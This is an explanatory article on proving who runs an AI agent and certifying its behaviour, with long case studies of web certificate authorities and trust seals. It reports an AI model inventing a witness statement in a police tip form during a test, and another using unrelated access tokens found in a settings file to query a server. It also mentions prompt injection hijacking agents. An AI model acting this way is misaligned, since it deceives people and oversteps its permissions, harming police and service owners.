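# Identity and certification for AI agents on the open internet

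## What an agent can be asked to prove

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on websites, online services or other agents, such as by filling in forms, buying goods, sending messages or requesting records. A website that receives a request from an agent can usually see only a network address and whatever the software declares about itself, and few agents declare anything. Identity and certification for agents are methods for learning who runs an agent, whom it acts for, and whether anyone has checked how it behaves. Engineers and lawmakers built comparable methods for websites, email and telephone calls, and several groups are now building them for agents. With all of these methods, a check strict enough to keep out unvetted agents (those that nobody the site trusts has vouched for) tends to give somebody power over who gets in.

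### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved killings. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and the model left the name and contact fields empty. Nobody had told it to deceive the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was running a test in which the model invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal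 data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide investigator. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story on a radio station's site. (Anthropic's own note gives 8 October.) The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour and puts their real-world impact at "minimal", which seems fair as a measure of the damage. Even so, the department held an invented witness statement for more than eleven weeks without knowing that software had written it.

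If Anthropic had attached to every request in that test a proof of origin that the police site could check, the site could have refused tips from software or put them in a separate queue. The officer who opened the tip on 19 July would have known which company to call. A large part of the department's complaint was that the tip passed for the word of a human witness, and the proof would have prevented that. All of this assumes that the site had software to check the proof and a rule for acting on it. The proof would not have shortened the delay if the tip had still sat unread in a spam folder.

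The invented tip came from a gap in the instructions for one test. Proof of origin would have correctly shown where the tip came from, but the model would still have sent it. Vetting would probably not have stopped it either, since Anthropic is a well-known company that publishes test results with each model release, and most schemes for admitting agents would have admitted this agent.

It was also an easy case, because Anthropic had no reason to hide. An operator that wanted to plant a false tip would send no proof, and its message would look much like one from a frightened neighbour who left the name field blank. The police form accepts such messages, and requiring everyone to prove who they are would presumably deter some real witnesses.

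### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

A case like this involves four parties. The agent is the software that acts. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent and controls any keys the agent uses to prove its origin. The user is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The receiving party, here the police department, must decide whether to deal with the agent. Anthropic was both operator and user in Philadelphia. More often the two are different, as when a traveller asks a company's agent to book a hotel. The hotel may then want to know about both, because proof that the request came from the company's servers does not show that the traveller asked for the room.

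"Verifying" an agent can mean several things. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identity binding, certification and agent IDs.

Identity binding links an agent, or particular actions of an agent, to a legal person who can answer for them. Somebody must establish who the person or company is, and somebody must tie that identity to the agent. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's licence plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without displaying the driver's name. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only on proper request, much as internet providers hand over subscriber details in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues expect binding to make harm easier to redress and to help courts apply existing law, for instance by providing evidence that an agent did enter a contract for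 a particular person. But they acknowledge that any such scheme collects personal information that can leak, and that the mere threat of exposure can deter whistleblowers, so they do not want binding in every use of agents.

Certification means making, checking and withdrawing claims about an agent's properties or behaviour, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human approval, and how it handles confidential data. The user, the operator or an outside auditor might make these claims. Deciding how much of an agent's behaviour anyone can honestly certify is harder, and the paper warns that a certificate should contain only what current science allows people to know.

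Binding and assurance can exist without each other. A convicted fraudster can run an agent under his own verified name, which binds the agent to him perfectly but gives no assurance about the agent. An auditor can vouch that an agent deletes card numbers after use without anyone disclosing whose agent it is. Philadelphia needed binding to know whom to call. To know whether to believe the tip, the department would have needed a reason to think this particular statement was true, which neither binding nor any ordinary certificate provides.

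*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent ID made up of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are any facts worth attaching to it. For a basic version, the paper suggests attaching a system card (the developer's document on what a system can do and how it performed in tests), a database of past incidents, and links to the IDs of any agents that created the agent or were created by it. Different viewers can see different amounts of what the ID contains, so a government investigator might see the user's name while a shop sees only that a name exists.

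The 2024 paper also lists four conditions for relying on such an ID. The ID must arrive unaltered. Its claimed author must be its real author. It must belong to the agent presenting it, rather than being copied from another agent by an attacker. And the receiving party must trust the author. Existing cryptography can do much to ensure the first three. The paper leaves trust aside as too socially complex to cover in the space available. That is reasonable in a paper about technical design, but who holds power in an ID system depends mostly on who is trusted.

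### Why an agent is harder to identify than a person or a server

"Claude Haiku 4.5" is the name of a model, and many copies of a model can run at once, for different users and with different instructions. A person, by contrast, has one body and usually one legal name, and a server has an address and tends to do the same job from day to day. Giving the model a prompt, tools and memory produces a configured agent. Starting that agent on a task for a particular user creates an instance, which Chan and colleagues compare to a running program as opposed to the program file. Receiving parties deal with instances, but most published safety information is about models.

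| Level | In the Philadelphia case | What can change while the name stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anthropic | Its staff, its policies, every model it runs |
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Who runs it, its instructions, its tools |
| Configured agent | Haiku 4.5 with the instructions for that test | The pages it visits and the tasks it picks |
| Instance | The run that reached the police form | Whatever it has read since it started |

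The last row is hard to certify because an agent reads text as it works, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text (prompt injection). An instance that was trustworthy earlier may now be working for the attacker. Chan and colleagues describe an auditor who inspects the instance's whole history as it runs and adds a new certificate to its ID if the history is clean. This would address the problem, but the auditor would see everything the user had told the agent. A certificate for the configured agent is cheaper and more private, but it cannot rule out a recent injection.

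Assigning IDs to instances requires deciding what counts as a new instance. The 2024 paper proposes identifiers in two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. Under this scheme, a reloaded session keeps its old ID, because its past still affects its behaviour. If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID with a link to the common ancestor. A retrained system gets a new system identifier, because further training changes how it behaves. These rules are sensible, but a user can defeat them by copying the text of an old session into a new one, which gives the new instance a clean record.

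The same paper also describes a user whose agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different companies, and has each one make scam telephone calls. If every sub-agent carries an ID that links to its parent, investigators can follow the links from the calls back to the user. They can't do this if one company in the chain issues no IDs, or if the user runs the sub-agents on rented computers. The telephone company can respond by refusing calls from agents without an ID, but then agents need the ID to make calls, and it is no longer just a tool for investigation.

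The identifiers that sites already use do not fill the gap. Many users can share one network address, and addresses change. An access token, the string of characters that a service issues so that software can log in, works only at that service and often admits anyone who holds it. Bot Mutiny describes another case from Anthropic's October report that shows this weakness. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, read the settings file of a local government's property map, found working access tokens that had nothing to do with Claude, and used them to query the server behind the map.

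### Keys, signatures and names

Digital signatures avoid sending the secret at all. An operator's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that the operator keeps and a public key that it gives to everyone. To sign a message *m*, the software combines it with the private key and produces a signature *s*:

*s* = Sign(private key, *m*)

Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then run a check:

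Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = true or false

The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has altered the message since. With well-chosen keys, no known method lets an ordinary attacker derive the private key from the public one. An eavesdropper could still record a signed message and send it again, so in practical schemes the signature also covers the time and the intended recipient. A thief who copies the private key can sign as its owner until the owner revokes the key so that receiving parties stop accepting it.

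A signature by itself ties a message to a key but doesn't show whose key it is. The most common way to find out on the internet is through a domain name, such as anthropic.com. The Domain Name System, or DNS, is a shared directory that computers use to look up the network address for a name, and the holder of a name can publish other records there too, including a public key. If the police site had found Anthropic's key through anthropic.com and the signature had passed the check, it could have concluded that whoever controls anthropic.com had sent the tip. This is nearly as good as knowing the company if the name is famous, but it establishes very little if somebody registered the name yesterday. Linking a name to a legal person takes a separate check by someone who looks at documents.

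One person can also generate a million key pairs in an afternoon and register a new domain for a few dollars. This allows what security researchers call a Sybil attack, in which someone creates many false identities to gain influence or escape blame. Chan and colleagues give the example of rigging an online vote, and mention a man who made millions of dollars from Spotify by generating songs and setting up fake accounts to play them. Signatures do not prevent such attacks, because each false identity can produce valid ones. Requiring an expensive or scarce resource for each identity limits them, and whoever controls that resource gains a say in who may take part.

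### Issuing proofs and deciding which ones count

Advocates of many schemes call them "decentralised", which can refer either to who may issue attestations or to who decides which ones count. An attestation is a signed statement by one party about another. It could come from a single authority, a hundred competing auditors or anybody with a key. Whoever issues the attestations, each receiving party might choose for itself which to accept, or nearly all of them might adopt the same list from the same supplier.

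Even if a thousand auditors could issue attestations for agents, one security company that filters visitors for a large share of websites could decide which auditors to trust. That company would be a gatekeeper, a party whose decision alone can shut an agent or an issuer out of much of the internet. Conversely, a government office might be the only issuer of some credential but have little power over agents because most sites do not ask for it. Chan and colleagues use "decentralized" in another sense, for agents that users run themselves without a company in between. Those users have the most to lose if sites begin to require proofs that only large operators can easily get. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service that would issue IDs to these users, modeled on one that already does so for websites.

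Agents now have to prove something to strangers, as websites, email senders and telephone companies have had to. Four questions show how the schemes for doing this differ.

1. What does the proof establish? It may tie a message to a key, a domain name, a company or a user, or it may vouch for how an agent behaves. People readily take one of these for another, and a valid signature is easy to mistake for a good character.

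2. Who decides which proofs count? The issuer's name is on the proof, but the power may belong to whoever maintains the list of acceptable issuers, and that party may never deal with an agent directly.

3. What happens to those without proof? A site can refuse them, restrict them or merely record that the proof was missing. Chan and colleagues favoured limited experiments in which agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps at a slower rate, with requirements reserved for settings such as large payments and contact with humans. A police tip form would seem to belong in the last group.

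4. How does a bad actor get expelled, and what does it cost to come back? A site that cancels an agent's access token stops it there and nowhere else. Revoking an attestation reaches every site that checks for revocation, but the operator may return under another name. A fresh key is free and a fresh domain costs a few dollars. A new company takes some paperwork, while a second legal identity for a human being is, for most people, very hard to get.

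## Web certificates: many issuers, a few browsers that decide

Websites have had to prove their identity to strangers since the mid-1990s, when shops first asked customers to type card numbers into a browser. Then as now, a certificate authority, or CA, checks that somebody controls a domain name and then signs a certificate, a small file that ties the name to a public key. In *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*, MK counts roughly a hundred organisations whose signatures every major browser accepts, so on paper nobody is in charge.

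### How a site gets a certificate

Suppose a hotel owner wants a certificate for her website. The software on her server generates a key pair, keeps the private key, and sends the public key and the domain name to a certificate authority (CA). The CA replies with a random string and asks the software to publish it at a set address on the site or in the domain's DNS records. Only someone who controls the name should be able to do that. The CA checks for the string from several places on the internet, so that an attacker who has hijacked one network route cannot fool it. If the string is there, the CA signs the certificate. The exchange can take seconds and happen without human involvement.

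The CA does not use its most valuable key for this. It keeps a root key locked away and uses it only to sign certificates for intermediate keys, which do the daily signing. Browsers come with a list of roots that they accept, called a root store. When a guest opens the hotel's page, the browser runs three signature checks:

Verify(root key, intermediate certificate, *s*₁) = true

Verify(intermediate key, hotel's certificate, *s*₂) = true

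Verify(hotel's key, this connection, *s*₃) = true

The browser checks that the server holds the private key that goes with the certificate, because anybody can copy a public certificate but not its private key. The browser also compares the name in the certificate with the name in the address bar and checks the expiry date.

Any CA in a browser's root store can sign a certificate for any name. The browser would accept a certificate for google.com from a small regional CA that Google had never dealt with, so every site depends on the security of the worst-run CA in the store.

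### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate proves that its holder controls a name, but not that the holder is honest, so criminals can get one as easily as legitimate businesses can. PhishLabs, a security company that tracks fraudulent sites, found certificates on a quarter of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017, on 49% a year later and on 84% at the end of 2020. In March 2017, Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a certificate seller, searched the records of one issuer of free certificates and found 15,270 with "PayPal" in the name. He estimated from a sample that about 97% of them belonged to phishing sites. The issuer had not made a mistake, because the phishers did control those names.

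Many people mistook the padlock in the address bar for a sign that a site was safe. Google reported that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood what it meant, and Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon in 2023.

From 2007, CAs and browser makers promoted Extended Validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA checked company registers and confirmed the applicant's legal identity. Browsers showed the company's name in green beside the address. In the terms used for agents, EV certificates added identity binding to control of a name.

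Displaying the company name in the address bar did not work. *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson et al., 2007) asked 27 people to sort 12 websites into real and fake, and found that EV did not help them spot lookalike addresses or fake browser windows drawn inside a page. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson et al., 2019) reports a much larger study by Google, which removed the company name for some Chrome users and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Removing the name made no difference on most measures.

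The company names were also weaker evidence than they seemed. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it. The well-known payments company of that name is registered in Delaware. Carroll did this for $177 in less than an hour, without giving any false information. Safari stopped showing the company name in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it to a secondary menu in 2019.

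These experiments tested whether people notice a label, not whether the label is useful. Software that looked up a company's registration number would not overlook it the way a hurried shopper does. Verified legal identity could therefore prove more useful to sites checking agents than it was to people checking sites. Verifying identity would still not check conduct, which sellers of trust seals such as TRUSTe did on the web.

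### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, traces how an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the network that held its signing servers on 1 July. The intruder produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July and compromised all eight signing servers. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not be sure they had found them all, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar generally kept on the compromised servers.

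DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July. It revoked 128 certificates immediately, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, according to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*. On 28 July the company found evidence that computers in Iran were checking rogue certificates. It did not warn the browser makers, and it had missed a certificate that covered every Google subdomain. Somebody used that certificate for weeks to impersonate Google to people in Iran. The attack came to light at the end of August, after an Iranian Gmail user saw a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites should use.

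Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several people can share an address and one person can use several. The count came from DigiNotar's server, which victims' browsers had contacted to check whether the certificate was still valid, so this standard safety check had run hundreds of thousands of times without protecting the victims.

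Browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the business as effectively finished, and the Dutch government had to replace certificates across its online services.

### Public logs

Only DigiNotar could have known which certificates it had signed. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency to change that. Before issuing a certificate, a CA submits it to several public logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually a day. Chrome has required SCTs for all new certificates since April 2018, and Safari and Firefox followed.

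A log is append-only, meaning that its operator cannot quietly delete or change an entry. The method relies on a hash function H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the file changes at all. The log hashes certificates in pairs, then hashes the pairs, and so on up to a single value. For four certificates this is:

top = H( H(H(*c*₁), H(*c*₂)), H(H(*c*₃), H(*c*₄)) )

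The log operator signs and publishes the top value. To prove that *c*₃ is in the log, the operator only has to supply H(*c*₄) and the combined hash of the first pair. Anyone with *c*₃ can then recompute the top value. The proof grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's. An operator could still show different logs to different people, but anyone who compared the signed top values would detect it.

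None of this stops a CA from signing a bad certificate, but it lets the domain's owner, or any hobbyist, find it afterwards. In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, signed by a subsidiary of Symantec, then one of the largest issuers. Symantec admitted to 23 improper test certificates, but Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec's next count added 164 certificates for real domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. After further discoveries in 2017, Google decided to withdraw Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert (Jing and Li, 2025, *Google cuts trust in Chunghwa Telecom's certificates*). A CA could no longer count on settling such matters privately, because outsiders could check its account and a browser maker was ready to act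 on what they found.

### Revocation and shorter lifetimes

A CA can revoke a certificate before it expires, but for years browsers rarely detected revocations in time. They could download the CA's list of revoked certificates, which might be large and out of date, or query the CA's server about each certificate, which revealed to the CA which sites people were visiting. If the server did not respond, most browsers loaded the page anyway, because blocking it would have made sites unreachable whenever a CA had a technical fault. Adam Langley, then a Google engineer, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually block the query too.

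Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to users in the background. This works well for browsers but much less well for other software. Separately, CAs have trouble with customers who are slow to replace certificates. Nick France, chief technology officer of the issuer Sectigo, told The Stack (2025) that revoking a certificate just takes clicking a button, but some customers must send a person to a physical machine to install the replacement.

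The industry's answer is to let certificates die sooner. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted a schedule proposed by Apple:

| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | How long a CA may reuse its check of the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
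| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

If a thief steals a key at a random moment and nobody revokes the certificate, the thief can use the key for half the certificate's lifetime on average, or about 199 days under the old limit and 24 under the final one. The drawback of short lifetimes is that every site must return to an issuer every few weeks, and an issuer can cut off a customer just by declining to renew.

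No issuer voted against the schedule. In 2019, however, the browser makers had backed a limit of about a year, and most issuers voted it down. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would refuse new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days, and the issuers complied.

### Free certificates and warnings

Certificates did little for the web while most sites had none. For a long time they cost money and were troublesome to install. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer that opened to the public in December 2015, made them free and automatic. Browsers loaded 58% of pages over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that certificates make possible, in June 2017 and 81% by February 2020, according to Let's Encrypt. Chan and colleagues modelled their free agent IDs on Let's Encrypt.

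Over the same years, Google used Chrome to discourage sites from operating without HTTPS. In January 2017 Chrome began marking unencrypted pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. In October 2025 Google announced that Chrome would ask users for permission before first opening any public site without HTTPS.

Free certificates and browser warnings arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The order probably mattered, though, because by the time Chrome marked every unencrypted page, the owner of a small site could get a certificate free in a few minutes. A site that demanded proofs from agents before a similar service existed to issue them would mostly shut out individuals.

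### Removing an issuer

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root programme, a team that decides which roots belong in the company's root store. Removing a root used to break every site that used the issuer. Certificates now carry timestamps from independent logs, so Chrome can instead refuse only those that an issuer signs after a chosen date. Existing certificates keep working until they expire, and the issuer cannot avoid the cut-off by backdating new ones.

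Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, lost Chrome's trust in this way. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes technical faults going back to 2020 and promises that the company later broke. Mozilla listed the problems in May 2024 and asked for a formal response. Google announced its decision on 27 June. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and "unmet improvement commitments", and the final version sets the cut-off at 11 November. Apple and Mozilla followed with cut-offs of 15 and 30 November, according to DigiCert, a competing issuer.

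Wilkinson (2024) replied for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*. He called the company "disappointed" but conceded most of the facts. Entrust had misread the rules, issued more faulty certificates while trying to fix the problem, and let customers keep them past the five-day deadline for revocation. He described the additional errors as "non-security related". In January 2025, Entrust announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo (Entrust, 2025).

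Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary were next, with a cut-off of 31 July 2025. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives almost the same reasons as for Entrust. The Stack reports that Chunghwa issued 12,911 faulty certificates in 2024 and resisted revoking them on schedule because that might disrupt air traffic control, hospitals and the power grid. The company replied to Google's decision that its certificates were technically sound, that it had missed policy deadlines but leaked no keys, and that Edge and Safari still accepted it. But according to Jing and Li, it stopped issuing website certificates on 1 August and aimed to regain Chrome's trust by March 2026.

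Both companies were arguing, in effect, that nobody had been hurt. Google holds that an issuer able to impersonate any website has to be reliable in small things, because outsiders can see little else. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a practitioner's essay, defends this position and treats "non-security relevant" as a standard excuse. Google's position is reasonable, but it makes removal a judgement about a company's character, and the company can't appeal to an outside body.

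### Weak keys at eMudhra

The largest case of 2026 involved real danger. On 17 October a researcher called Wayne told the root programmes that he had the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA, and proved it by signing a message with each key. He had not needed to break in, because eMudhra had generated the keys with almost no randomness. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) explains that anyone could have worked them out from the public certificates since April 2025. Neither eMudhra's controls nor the root programmes had caught the fault in those eighteen months.

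Google and Mozilla reacted within hours. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) puts the first report at 18:05 UTC, and Chrome blocked the keys without an update. Mozilla's Dennis Jackson writes in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla heard at 20:06 and had blocked the keys in Firefox by 22:59. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. The public logs contained no certificates signed with the weak keys, so nobody could have used such a certificate against a browser that requires log timestamps.

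Other software was more exposed. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) warns that command-line tools on the Mac, such as curl and git, could keep accepting the certificates until a later update. Programming languages and Linux systems needed their own updates. Many AI agents reach the web through such software, so an agent visiting a bank's website could have had less protection than a person using a browser.

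Sectigo had also signed certificates for six of the eight keys, so those keys could be traced to one of its roots as well as to eMudhra's. Removing eMudhra's root alone would not have stopped browsers from trusting those six. Cross-signing helps a new issuer gain acceptance, but it also spreads the damage when that issuer fails.

eMudhra said that it had revoked the intermediates within 14 hours, that it had issued no website certificates from them, and that nobody had breached its infrastructure, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). The last point is weak comfort, as an attacker would not have needed to breach anything. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would "voluntarily withdraw" from the global website certificate business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue. Its shares fell 20% that day, Free Press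 Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* (2026) reports.

Google also acted against eMudhra's remaining root, although Wayne's report was not about that root. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) sets a cut-off of 16 November because eMudhra had not convincingly answered questions about how it handled keys. The burden of proof thus lay with the issuer. Others were affected too. Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public file on the incident, links to complaints that two Indian government sites would not load.

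### Is there a gatekeeper?

Several facts support the claim that nobody controls this system. Issuers and browser makers write the common rules together, and Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) acknowledges that no single organisation, Google included, can grant exceptions to them. A company can add any root to its own computers. Google cannot apply its list of trusted roots in Chrome on iPhones, because Apple does not allow it.

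The same policy reserves decisions about the root store to Google's "sole discretion", and it goes beyond the common rules. From March 2027 every issuer must offer automated issuance, and from September 2027 Chrome will accept at most two roots per issuer. Chrome, like Mozilla, is also phasing out roots with keys more than 15 years old. These rules apply even to issuers that have done nothing wrong. DigiCert, for example, told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) that three of its roots would leave Chrome's store on 1 July because Google wants roots that serve only websites. Google does consult issuers, and in *Moving Forward, Together* it credits their feedback with shaping the age limit. But Google makes the final decisions, and because it also runs its own CA, it is deciding whether Chrome accepts its competitors' roots.

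A site needs a certificate that works for all its visitors, which makes the set of useful issuers an intersection:

useful issuers = Apple's list ∩ Google's list ∩ Microsoft's list ∩ Mozilla's list

An issuer needs the trust of every company to be in that set, so any one of them can remove it. Chunghwa Telecom stopped issuing certificates after it lost Chrome's trust, although Edge and Safari still trusted it, because Chrome had about 66% of the world market, according to figures cited by Jing and Li. Firefox's share is modest, but Mozilla's decisions also affect much non-browser software that copies its list. At least two companies, and probably four, can therefore effectively block an issuer of web certificates.

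Browsers have much less power over websites than over issuers. If Chrome stops trusting a site's issuer, the site has months to switch to one of dozens of others, including Let's Encrypt, which is free. The browsers' root programmes have used their power mostly to make issuers more careful, and they publish their reasons. But sites can switch easily partly because issuers require so little of them, so a phishing site that imitates PayPal can switch as easily as a hotel's site can.

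On the web, the visitor's browser checks the site's certificate, so browser makers keep the list of accepted issuers. When an agent visits a site, the site would check the agent's certificate instead. Proposals to give agents certificates, such as the Agent Name Service, can reuse the web's signatures and public logs, but sites would need their own lists of accepted issuers.

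## Trust seals and the certification of behaviour

A web certificate confirms a site's domain name, and Extended Validation adds only the name of the company behind the site. In the late 1990s, several organisations began to certify how websites behaved. A website that met their requirements could display a trust seal, a small badge on its registration or checkout page. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which certified that a site told visitors what it did with their personal data and did what it said. Microsoft and eBay displayed the TRUSTe seal. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy rules.

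### Were sites with the seal any better?

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that held TRUSTe's seal with sites that did not. To measure conduct independently of TRUSTe, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different single-use email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His sample was roughly half a million of the web's most visited sites, from a list supplied by a large US internet provider.

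| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy, according to SiteAdvisor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnline's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Certified sites are bigger and do more, which may explain a good part of why they look worse, but probably not all of it. When Edelman controlled for traffic and the type of domain (.com, .org or other), the estimated effect shrank by about a fifth. He then looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, since these have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. About half of the original effect remained, and it was still statistically significant.

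TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse over time. Edelman took old member lists from the Internet Archive and looked up each site's rating at the time of the study. None of the 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating, compared with 1.8% of the 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4% presumably because it includes members too obscure for the internet provider's list. The method assumes that a site that was bad in 2006 had always been bad.

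BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter than TRUSTe, which relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. BBBOnline applicants had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules on privacy. Three of the 287 BBBOnline members failed, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, but a difference that small could be luck. BBBOnline also stayed small. It had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

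TRUSTe (2006), replying to an early version of the study, said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named had left, and that another had appeared on its public list because of a database error. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the departed members, Maxmoolah, had held the seal for more than 13 months, and that some sites had stayed on the list by mistake for at least 17 months.

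The refusal rate is weak evidence because it doesn't show whether the refused applicants were the bad ones. TRUSTe's point about SiteAdvisor is stronger. Registering one email address with Maxmoolah brought 485 messages a week, but the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, and TRUSTe did not limit how much email a member could send. The seal could therefore be accurate about whether a site met TRUSTe's rules and still mislead nearly everyone who saw it.

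The FTC eventually acted over a narrower matter, TRUSTe's public claim that it rechecked every member each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and had let members keep describing it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. TRUSTe said that it had missed less than 10% of the reviews, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC (2015) made the order final in March 2015. Advocacy groups called the sum too low to deter anyone. The FTC replied that it was "a significant portion" of what clients had paid for the missing reviews, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, so TRUSTe apparently kept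 some of the money for reviews it had not done.

### Adverse selection, with numbers

Economists call Edelman's explanation adverse selection. It occurs when the people most eager to accept an offer are the ones the offerer least wants, and the offerer cannot tell them apart from the others. For example, people who expect to be ill are more eager to buy health insurance. Similarly, a famous shop gains little from a trust seal because customers already trust it, while a site that makes its money from spam gains much more.

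Suppose there are 10,000 sites, of which 250 (2.5%) are bad, and that 195 of the good sites (2%) and 15 of the bad ones (6%) apply for a seal. If the issuer approves everyone, 15 of the 210 sites with seals are bad, or 7.1%. A visitor who looks for the seal is then nearly three times as likely to land on a bad site as one who picks at random.

Now let the issuer check applicants, and suppose the check never rejects a good site:

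| Bad applicants stopped | Bad holders | All holders | Share of holders that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 210 | 7.1% |
| 6 of 15 | 9 | 204 | 4.4% |
| 10 of 15 | 5 | 200 | 2.5%, the same as all sites |
| 13 of 15 | 2 | 197 | 1.0% |

An issuer that stops 6 of the 15 is doing real work, and its seal is still worse than none. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if good sites hold it more often than bad ones do:

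P(seal | good) > P(seal | bad)

A site holds the seal if it applies and passes, so the condition becomes:

P(apply | good) × P(pass | good) > P(apply | bad) × P(pass | bad)

In the example, bad sites are three times as likely to apply, so good applicants must be more than three times as likely as bad ones to pass for the seal to count in a site's favour. The check therefore has to reject over two-thirds of the bad applicants, or more than 73% if it also wrongly rejects a fifth of the good ones. By Edelman's counts, TRUSTe would have had to refuse about 28 of its 50 bad members, and lose none of the good ones, before its seal stopped counting against a site.

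TRUSTe had little reason to be that strict. It earned up to $7,999 a year from each member and nothing from applicants it refused. Edelman found a report of only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a member to change anything. A higher fee would not have helped much, because the sites that profit most from misplaced trust can afford to pay the most for a seal.

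Edelman suggests that visitors are slow to learn to ignore such a seal, so companies still have a reason to buy one. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies hoping to avoid regulation, and later members could benefit for years from the reputation those companies had given the seal.

### What someone could certify about an agent

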